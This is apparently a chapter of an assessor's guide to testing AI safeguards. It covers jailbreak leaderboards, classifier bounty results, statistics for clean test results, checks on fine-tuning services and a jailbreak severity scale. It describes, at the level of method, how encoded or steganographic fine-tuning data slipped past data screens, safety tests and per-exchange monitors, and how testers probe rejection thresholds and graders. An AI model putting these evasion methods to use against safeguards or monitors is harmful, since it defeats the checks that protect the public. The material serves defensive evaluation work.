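The chat app and the API can respond differently to the same prompt, as they do for Fable 5 when a classifier flags a request, so each needs its own red-teaming runs. Each model variant also needs its own runs, because safeguards can differ between variants. OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations to Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, but not to Luna, the smallest.

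Agents differ more, because a serious cyberattack takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help requires dozens to hundreds of turns, and argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's costs rise exponentially. Suppose an attack has a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards at each turn. It would look devastating in a chat test, but the chance of completing 100 turns without a block is

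0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

This assumes that one block ends the task. If the attacker can retry the blocked step and carry on, 100 successful turns take only about 105 attempts on average. An agent test should therefore record whether the attacker can resume after a block, and how many blocks occur before the developer restricts the account.

UK AISI's tests of Fable 5 gave different results for single questions and multi-step tasks. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that AISI tested the final launch version and, in only a few hours, developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, AISI had extended the jailbreak to malicious tool use over several steps. It did not get the model to carry out a long attack from start to finish.

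AISI's jailbreak worked for single questions, partly worked for agents, and had not produced a full attack when the testing ended. Anthropic describes the cyber classifiers in its system card as effective at detecting cyber use, and wrote on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements are compatible with AISI's findings if "universal" means a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, including long tasks. But "no universal jailbreak" is a less informative summary, because a reader who sees only that would hardly guess that testers had got past the safeguards within hours.

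AISI's testing period was short. SC Media quotes a caveat that the results are interim and that AISI had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, so the hours spent are "not a measure of the relative robustness" of Fable 5. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but gives no hours, attempts or success rates for CAISI's tests.

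### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI published a comparison of four companies' models under nearly identical conditions. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The researchers applied all the attacks to requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

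Testing every attack on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 trials per model, so the testers worked in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each domain, and kept it in a domain only if it succeeded on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again requiring 50% success, and then on the domain's full set of 72, requiring 75%. The first stage took 60,000 trials per model and lost few good attacks, since one with a true success rate of 75% would pass about 97% of the time.

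| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

An attack counts as successful in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks met that standard, compared with 6% of the random ones. Expert and random attacks did best in the same domains, so the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently.

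The gap between the models is too large for any plausible error to explain, but the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The figures, though not the ranking of the models, also depend on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5. The technical report includes an estimate of $206, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable.

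The summary also claims that an attack that worked in every domain cost $58. But according to the technical report, none of the random or expert attacks was a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert attacks had worked in biology on Grok 4.3, so the newer version was apparently more resistant there.

Even the biology result is less reassuring than it looks, because the automated graders missed many successful attacks. Timm and colleagues compared the graders with human judgements on 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. If that 33% miss rate applied to every attack, a perfect biology jailbreak would score about 67% on average and fall short of the 75% bar.

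The true effect is probably smaller, because the miss rate comes from a mix of strong and weak answers, and the ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach the pass mark. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't affect the comparison between models, since the miss rates for Grok and Gemini were similar. But they could not measure a miss rate for Claude or GPT, because the 200 answers they checked from those models contained no real successes. Assessors who use automated grading should first measure the grader's miss rate, then set the pass mark to account for it.

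FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds can reliably get usable help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it in July. Failing is strong evidence of weak safeguards, because other companies already block these attacks with publicly described methods. Passing is much weaker evidence of good safeguards, because the tests used only chat requests through the API, with no agents, and did not adapt the attacks to the model's answers. The standard is a good first test for developers, because a model that fails it does not need more expensive testing until its safeguards improve.

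### Anthropic's classifier tests

Unlike a fixed list of attacks, human red-teamers can study a failed attempt and try something better. Cunningham and colleagues used them to compare four generations of Anthropic's classifiers, all trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers earned bounties for finding a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight target questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many rubric criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. Any attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

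| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Activation probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

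Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of requests, so it did not resist attacks by blocking nearly everything.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the newest system as the most robust of the four. That ranking is plausible, but the numbers in the last row are too small to establish it. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the third system, they would have found one or none close to half the time. The bounty terms, the target questions and the protected models also changed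 between some of the tests.

The third system shows that one group's failure to find a jailbreak does not rule out success by a better-equipped group. In half a million attempts, no bounty hunter found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

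These tests also didn't cover cyberattacks or Fable 5, which Anthropic released five months later with additional classifiers. They support claims about only one type of safeguard in one field, so an assessor would have to repeat them for other safeguards or fields.

### How much a clean result proves

When no attack succeeds, the assessor can still calculate how common successful attacks might be. Suppose a share p of all possible attacks would work, and testers pick n of them independently at random. The chance that none works is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the 95% upper bound. For 1,500 attacks,

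p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1500) ≈ 0.2%.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer, and testers call this shortcut the rule of three.

FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks don't quite fit the formula, because a person chose 500 of them. The 1,000 random attacks alone give a bound of 0.3%. Timm and colleagues calculate that their techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. If the random attacks were an even sample of these, up to 300,000 working jailbreaks could exist and the test could still have missed them all.

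The $14,200 figure comes from the same calculation. It is identical for every model and domain in which the random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it mainly reflects how long FAR.AI searched and does not measure the strength of Fable 5's safeguards. The figure applies only to an attacker who picks combinations at random from the same collection.

The bound is nearly irrelevant to real attackers because they learn from their failures. If a jailbreak requires the right choice at five points, with 20 options at each, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations, and 1,500 random guesses would find the right one about 0.05% of the time. An attacker who can tell when each choice is right needs at most 5 × 20 = 100 attempts. Live classifier labels provide nearly that much feedback. Ordinary users get much less, though a refusal that names the category of harm gives them some.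 Attackers can also invent techniques that aren't in anyone's collection.

### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

Several groups tested GPT-5.6 Sol around its release in July 2026 and reached results that seem incompatible.

| Tester | Access | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Public API | 1,500 fixed attacks in five domains | No universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI | Internal | Automated search using more than 700,000 GPU hours | Best attack solved 10.0% of CyberGym tasks, then 0% after fixes |
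| Four private red teams | Grey-box | Human and automated testing for over a month | Weaknesses that OpenAI mitigated before launch |
| UK AISI | Grey-box, including the exact policy wording | Several rounds, with fixes between them | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

AISI's jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. FAR.AI's result of zero doesn't contradict this, because FAR.AI tested neither agents nor adaptive attacks. It also tested the public version in the week after launch, when OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. Those fixes may explain part of the difference. AISI still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

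Similarly, the previous model, GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreak on the leaderboard, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI had developed one in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in agentic settings with many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

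People close to the leaderboard don't treat its zero as proof of safety either. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers, lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the advanced models for which testers have found universal jailbreaks.

For cybersecurity, an assessor should conclude that Sol resists cheap, fixed attacks but not a skilled team with inside information. None of these tests measured how long the same team would need with an ordinary account, which is the figure that matters most for the public API. AISI's figure in hours probably underestimates that time, and FAR.AI's $14,200 figure doesn't apply to such an attacker.

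All the jailbreaks AISI reported were in the cyber domain, and OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of a difficult set of biology cases, compared with 80.6% for cybersecurity. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol occasionally gave potentially hazardous information when the API's safeguards were off, so the classifiers matter for biology too. A single robustness score for the whole model would hide the difference between the two domains.

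OpenAI's drop from 10.0% to 0% shows only that the fix stopped one attack that the developers had already studied. To test whether the fix also removed the underlying weakness, the original testers should get the new version, permission to change their method, and at least as much time as the first jailbreak took them.

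## Testing a fine-tuning service before it opens

Customers of a fine-tuning service can train away a model's refusals, but the provider can stop a harmful job at six points. It can vet applicants, screen the training data, limit the training settings, test the finished model, run classifiers on its answers, and monitor how the customer uses it.

The best way to test these checks is to send jobs through the service from ordinary customer accounts before it opens to the public. The assessor needs openly harmful datasets, datasets that hide a harmful purpose, and legitimate datasets like those the provider expects from its customers. During the test, each check should record its result but let the job continue in an isolated environment. If the data screen stops a job, the assessor can't tell whether the later checks would have caught it.

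### What providers offer in 2026

OpenAI publishes the categories in which it tests fine-tuned models and what happens when a model fails. This makes its rules a useful example, even though the models are old and the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform.

Microsoft offers some of the same models on a different schedule. It gave companies until March 31, 2026 to become fine-tuning customers for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and it lets existing customers run tuned versions of GPT-4o until March 31, 2027. That is 11 weeks after OpenAI shuts the model down on its own platform. When a developer closes a route, an assessor should check whether a partner still offers it.

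Google lets customers tune a much newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as its tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that Google's cloud service did not screen training data. With Google's permission, an assessor can check whether this has changed by submitting some openly harmful examples.

Anthropic has offered fine-tuning only through Amazon. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one tunable Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, and only in one US region. But according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, that model reached its end of life on September 10, 2026 everywhere except six regions outside the US, which were due to follow in November. AWS allows private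 arrangements that keep a retired model running. An assessor should ask whether any exist and whether a newer Claude model has become tunable.

Bedrock also fine-tunes several of Meta's Llama models, the largest with 90 billion weights. Checks on the service give less protection for these models, because a customer whose job is rejected can download the weights and train them elsewhere. The assessor should ask how much easier the attack is through the service than on rented computers.

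### Who may apply

Identity checks deter people who want to stay anonymous and make it harder for a banned customer to return, but they reveal little about what a customer plans to do. To use OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, someone at the organisation had to upload pictures of their ID and face. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* reports that verification was fast and OpenAI accepted it immediately.

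Testers can apply for access as a new company with a vague business purpose, then apply again through a second organisation after the provider bans the first. The provider's screening fails if nobody asks what the model is for, or if the banned testers get back in.

A stricter option is to let only trusted partners fine-tune the model. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) suggested this in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* for models far more capable than those anyone can download. Their attack on GPT-4 had evaded several other checks. They carried it out through OpenAI's red-teaming programme and gave the company more than 90 days' notice before publishing. At that time, OpenAI limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted commercial partners.

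OpenAI currently admits only organisations that have used its fine-tuning service before. This keeps out attackers who open new accounts, but it can't replace vetting, because an attacker may steal or buy an old account.

### Screening the training data

A screening classifier catches openly harmful data well but can miss harmful data that is encoded. When Halawi and colleagues submitted harmful examples in plain English, OpenAI's moderation model flagged 99% of them and the company rejected the job. They then submitted data that taught GPT-4 a private code and contained the harmful examples only in that code. The moderation model flagged nothing, and the training went ahead. Rejecting text that looks like gibberish would not solve the problem, because the researchers also built a version that hid its messages in ordinary English.

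The rule for rejecting a dataset matters as much as the classifier. Halawi and colleagues describe a rule that rejected a dataset for a single flagged example. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) quotes later documentation saying that OpenAI rejects a dataset with "too many" violating examples. A threshold avoids rejecting honest customers' data over a few odd lines, but it lets attackers dilute harmful examples with harmless ones, as Murphy and colleagues did. To find the threshold, testers can submit datasets in which the same harmful examples make up 100%, 10%, 2% and 0.5% of the data and the rest is harmless, then record the share at which jobs start to get through without an alert.

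The categories can also leave gaps. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, lists violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. A dataset of virology protocols or exploit code may contain none of these. A provider worried about weapons or cyberattacks needs a classifier for those subjects, and the test datasets should include technical material with no violent language.

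### Settings, checkpoints and graders

Limits on the training settings can reduce the damage from a harmful job that passes the screen. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* lets customers choose the number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the adapter size. Testers should run the same job at the default settings and at the extremes customers can choose, since the persona attack on GPT-3.5 worked far better with longer training. The limits have failed if any permitted combination of settings removes the model's refusals.

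A minimum dataset size gives little protection. OpenAI requires at least ten examples, but Qi and colleagues needed only ten to remove most of GPT-3.5's refusals. An attacker can also pad a small dataset with harmless text to meet the minimum.

OpenAI also lets customers start a new job from a model they have already tuned, so someone could spread harmful training over several jobs that each look minor. Testers should try this and check whether the screen covers the earlier jobs or only the latest dataset.

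A single fine-tuning job can also produce more than one usable model. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model, after each of the last three passes through the training data. It describes a safety test of "the resulting model", so the assessor should confirm that the test covers every checkpoint a customer can run. The check has failed if an earlier checkpoint answers requests that the final model refuses.

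Reinforcement fine-tuning needs a separate check for the customer's grader. OpenAI lets customers write graders that reward accuracy, style, safety or any other measure, so a grader could reward harmful answers even if the dataset contains none. Testers should submit harmless-looking prompts with a grader that gives refusals a low score. If the job runs, the provider is screening the dataset but not the grader.

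### The safety test of the tuned model

OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories and blocks it from deployment if too many answers fail in any category. The customer receives a message that lists the failed categories. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and checks the answers for the same four kinds of harm it looks for in the training data.

These tests can catch accidents and careless attacks, but they cover the most severe harms less well. None of OpenAI's 13 categories is specific to biological weapons or cyberattacks. The closest is "illicit", which covers instructions for illegal acts, with shoplifting as the example. A model might pass this broad category on average and still help with a pathogen, so the assessor should add the requests that red-teamers used on the chat and API routes. The test should also include prompts that supply the start of a compliant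 answer, and open-ended questions that can reveal emergent misalignment.

Even a thorough test in plain English can miss a deliberate attack. The GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues had tuned refused all 520 plainly worded harmful requests, while the original GPT-4 complied with 0.6%, so the compromised model looked slightly safer. The tuned model complied with 99.4% of the same requests when they were written in the attack's private code. A model tuned with a less careful version of the attack complied with 7.7% of the plain requests, which a safety test might have caught.

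Testers can look for hidden behaviour by putting harmful requests into the format of the customer's own training examples, since the model has learned to respond to that format. This will not find every trigger, so a provider should treat a pass as evidence only about the prompts it tried, and keep the later checks running.

The assessor also needs to know what happens after a job fails a check. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either of its checks. This is fair to honest customers, but it gives an attacker free attempts, and a message that names the failed categories adds feedback on each one. Testers should resubmit a failed job with small changes until it passes, and see whether anyone notices the repeated attempts.

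The provider should also block a model if the test fails to run. According to the title of a thread active in March 2026 on OpenAI's community forum, a GPT-4.1 mini job failed after three retries because of an internal error in a moderation test. Blocking the model is annoying for the customer but much safer than releasing it untested.

### Classifiers on the answers

Classifiers can block harmful answers from a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but only if they can recognise those answers as harmful. When Halawi and colleagues asked an ordinary GPT-4 to judge the coded answers, it flagged only 4.2% as harmful. The tuned GPT-4 flagged 99.2% of its own answers, because it had learned the code. A provider can't depend on a tuned model to check its own answers, because the attacker controls its training.

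*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, which favoured probes over other monitors, also reports how well each monitor performed on each encoding. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B for seven harmful encodings and for legitimate uses such as answering general questions and predicting protein function. They trained a probe on activations from several of these models, leaving out three of the encodings.

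| Monitor | Lowest detection rate on any of the seven encodings | Lowest detection rate on the three encodings new to the probe | Accuracy on models tuned for honest uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public moderation tool | 0% | 0% | 65.9% to 99.8% |
| Unmodified Claude model | 45.8% | 80.7% | 83.0% to 99.7% |
| The tuned model judging its own input | 87.4% | 88.5% | 86.0% to 99.9% |
| Probe on the tuned model's activations | 96.8% | 96.8% | 99.6% to 100% |

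The study's headline figure of more than 99% for the probe holds only on average across the encodings. An attacker can choose the encoding on which the probe does worst, where it missed 3.2% of harmful requests. The last column combines harmful and harmless prompts, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. The researchers call the probe's false alarms "low to moderate".

The probe's success depended on its training data. When the researchers trained it only on plain text, it detected few of the unfamiliar encodings. Adding one family of encodings to the training data improved detection greatly. The researchers did not test the probe against attackers who know about it and adapt. They also dropped two stronger encodings because the tuned model couldn't produce harmful answers in them, though they expect future models to learn more sophisticated encodings.

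The risk from training on encoded data therefore probably grows with the model's capability. Halawi and colleagues could not teach their code to GPT-3.5 effectively, but GPT-4 learned it. GPT-4 was less capable in code than in English, but when answering a set of science questions in code, it still did better than Llama 2 70B, a leading open model at the time. A provider that opens fine-tuning for a larger model can't rely on tests that found no problem in a smaller one.

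Davies and colleagues found a more basic problem for classifiers that check one exchange at a time. They trained GPT-4o so that small, natural variations in its harmless answers stood for the answers to harmful multiple-choice questions. Each training example and each later exchange was a permitted request with an ordinary reply, so a classifier checking it alone has nothing to detect. Blocking such exchanges would also mean blocking identical ones from honest customers.

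OpenAI's service accepted the jobs. The researchers then added their own monitors, one for policy violations and one for suspicious exchanges. With both running, the two versions of the attack still obtained correct answers to 96.7% and 82.0% of 61 questions about explosives. The same monitors blocked between 66% and 77% of exchanges in Halawi and colleagues' encoded attacks. Monitoring for suspicious exchanges can therefore catch much of that older attack but has little effect on this one.

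The attack requires the provider to allow harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as asking a model to classify a dangerous question. A provider could forbid these requests, but some customers, such as content moderators, need them. The training data also need not contain harmful text. When Davies and colleagues trained only on harmless questions, the two versions still answered 96.7% and 98.4% of the explosives questions before monitoring.

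These results do not show that someone could build a weapon this way. Davies and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, where each exchange reveals one choice out of four. They did not test whether the model could supply detailed instructions, which would take a great many exchanges to extract, and they don't consider this the most practical attack. The study is better evidence that a provider needs to examine exchanges together than that this attack is an urgent danger.

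### Monitoring a customer's use

Monitoring can catch patterns that are hard to see in individual exchanges, such as thousands of similar requests with oddly regular replies. It works best if reviewers can see the customer's training data, failed jobs and later use together. For example, an account that submitted five rejected datasets before one passed deserves more attention than it would get based on its traffic alone.

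In a smaller experiment, Davies and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini up to nine phrasings for each hidden answer, and the model still learned the answers with little loss of accuracy. A monitor that only counts repeated phrases could therefore miss the pattern, and an attacker can also mix in harmless traffic.

To test monitoring, red-teamers should use a tuned model for a whole malicious project over days or weeks, while other testers imitate busy honest customers. The monitoring team should not know which accounts belong to the red-teamers. The assessor records how long the team takes to notice the project, how much help the red-teamers have obtained by then, and how many honest accounts the team investigates. When monitoring fails, it usually produces no alert, so the assessor has to compare the alerts with the red-teamers' own log.

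The exercise should end with the provider disabling the tuned model, its checkpoints and any models trained from it, on every platform that hosts them. If any of them still responds to requests afterwards, the provider's records of tuned models are incomplete.

### When one job fools every check

Suppose that the data screen, the safety test and the answer classifier each miss 10% of bad jobs. How many get through all three depends on whether they miss the same ones:

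P(all miss) = P(screen misses) × P(test misses, given that the screen missed) × P(classifier misses, given that both missed).

Suppose a screen and two other checks each miss 10% of bad fine-tuning jobs. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of bad jobs would get past all three, or 1 in 1,000. If every job that gets past the screen also gets past the other two checks, the share would be 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 10%, or 100 in 1,000.

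Testing each check separately can't distinguish these cases, because every check misses 10% in both. The assessor has to send the same bad jobs through all three and count how many each check misses among those that earlier checks missed. With 200 bad jobs, the expected numbers are:

| Bad jobs still undetected | If misses are independent | If the same jobs fool every check |
|---|---|---|
| After the data screen | 20 | 20 |
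| After the safety test | 2 | 20 |
| After the answer classifier | 0.2 | 20 |

Two hundred jobs are enough to tell these extremes apart, but not to prove the 0.1% figure. If none of the 200 fooled all three checks, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, by the rule of three. Supporting the 0.1% figure would take about 3,000 jobs, and they would have to be truly different, because repeating one attack tests only one idea.

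In the attack by Halawi and colleagues, one fine-tuning job passed both OpenAI's data screen and a test with plain harmful requests, and a GPT-4 classifier then missed nearly all of the tuned model's harmful answers. All three checks failed because none of them could decode the text. A fourth check that reads the same text in the same way would hardly have helped. A probe, a review of the whole account or a limit on who may apply is more likely to fail for a different reason.

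As with jailbreaks, the assessor should report the results for each type of attack, worst first, because an average can hide one type that nearly always works.

### The cost to honest customers

Independent checks are better against attackers but reject more honest jobs. If each of three checks wrongly rejects 2% of honest jobs and they make their mistakes independently, together they reject

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

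If they all reject the same legitimate jobs, the total stays at 2%. An assessor should measure this with legitimate datasets, especially from vaccine developers, security companies and others whose work resembles what the provider wants to block. The protein tasks in the study of encoded attacks are only a partial test, because most protein research looks nothing like weapons work.

Unexplained rejections also frustrate customers. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer on OpenAI's forum reports that almost all of a dataset passed the company's public moderation tool, yet OpenAI rejected it as unsafe for training. A user in another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, complains of having "the same data set blocked a month later". These complaints are unverified. A stricter private screen may be deliberate, since attackers could otherwise use the public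 tool to check whether their data would pass. But a provider that keeps its rules secret needs people who can review appeals quickly, and testers should file some appeals to see how long they take.

Protecting customers' privacy limits what the provider can investigate later. Microsoft evaluates each customer's tuned models in a private workspace, stores no training data as part of the evaluation, and keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed. For some hosted models, it lets customers delete a tuned model at any time. These terms are reasonable for a hospital or a bank, but, like zero data retention, they may leave little evidence for tracing earlier uses of a newly discovered attack. The provider could keep detailed test scores and a restricted copy of flagged data for a fixed period, and tell customers this before they upload anything.

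Honest customers also need protection from safety losses they didn't intend, which a fixed pass mark can miss. If a provider blocks models that answer more than 5% of harmful requests, a customer-service model that went from 0.5% to 4% would pass, even though it now fails eight times as often. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations, but many small companies have no suitable tests. The provider already has the results, so it should give every customer the scores from before and after training, even when the model passes. The customer can then add refusals to the training data, which usually recovers part of the loss, or decide that the original model with a better prompt is good enough.

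## Rating how serious a reported jailbreak is

Red-teamers, customers and outside researchers keep reporting jailbreaks after a model launches, and the developer can't treat every report as an emergency. Each fix takes engineers' time, and a stricter classifier usually blocks more harmless requests. With a single deadline for all reports, the developer would either rush fixes for trivial flaws or take too long to fix dangerous ones. A severity rating lets the developer set short deadlines for the jailbreaks that create the most risk.

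A shared rating also gives developers and governments a common way to discuss a flaw. Anthropic and the US government had no shared rating in June 2026, when they disagreed about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. Within days, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

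On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the ban would also have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

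Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic initially described it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by "verbal evidence". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and it feared that hostile actors could get past the model's guardrails. CNAS writes that the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Bove, citing Politico, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

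Anthropic then tested other models and found that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and many other weaker models could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless.

If these tests are right, they are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers very little help, but weaker evidence about how much the technique could help them. Amazon's researchers may have tried it only on easy flaws, and the same prompts might have worked on harder ones. A better test would apply the technique to vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test of this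 kind or say whether the weaker models had their usual safeguards on.

The government's case is harder to judge because officials made so little technical detail public. A credible source is a good reason to investigate quickly, but it doesn't show how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. The two sides were also on bad terms, and earlier in the year the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Outsiders had reason to want a rating from someone other than the company or the administration.

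On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to a set of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

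None of this settled how serious the jailbreak had been. The Commerce Department had issued its order because the old safeguards failed, yet according to Anthropic, the department's own testers at CAISI thought highly of both those safeguards and the new ones.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Project Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to find its level.

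Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public exploit software and comparable AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds it up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the answers that work. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

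Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Broader techniques score higher partly because a real attack usually needs several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to cover them all.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Capability gain, by contrast, concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak could therefore produce expert-level exploits but score low on ease of weaponization because it takes many retries and careful prompting.

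Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A published technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0. SecurityBrief UK describes an intermediate level for techniques that standard red-teaming would find.

The total sets the minimum rating. Anthropic can raise the final rating if the total seems to understate the risk. It says it might do this if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, the flaw has no quick fix, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

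Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in the widely used logging library Log4j. In two of its scenarios, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical model in December 2021 and gets it to find the flaw, which no other tool or model can find at that time, so the capability gain is large. If the jailbreak worked only on this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, and its total might be modest. The rating could still be raised, because Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that could justify a higher rating.

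In another scenario, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find the same flaw. Log4Shell is now public and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. The model does the same thing in each scenario, and the rating falls only because other tools can now detect the flaw.

Under this rule, the Amazon report's rating depends heavily on the first axis. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, the finding was CJS-0 and needed no further scoring. If the technique could also find flaws that those models could not, the other three axes would count and the rating could have been much higher. With the scale in place, both sides would at least have known to test whether weaker models could find the same flaws.

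The discoverability score is less well designed. A technique that a trusted company keeps confidential scores 0, even if its researchers found it within days and an attacker might find it just as quickly. A better measure would be how much work the discovery took, with a separate note of whether anyone has published the technique.

Adding the scores can also produce odd rankings. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public trick that is easy to use and works on many tasks but helps attackers only slightly would score

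1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13.

A confidential technique that produces expert-level attacks, works on a moderate range of tasks and needs skilled prompting might score

4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7.

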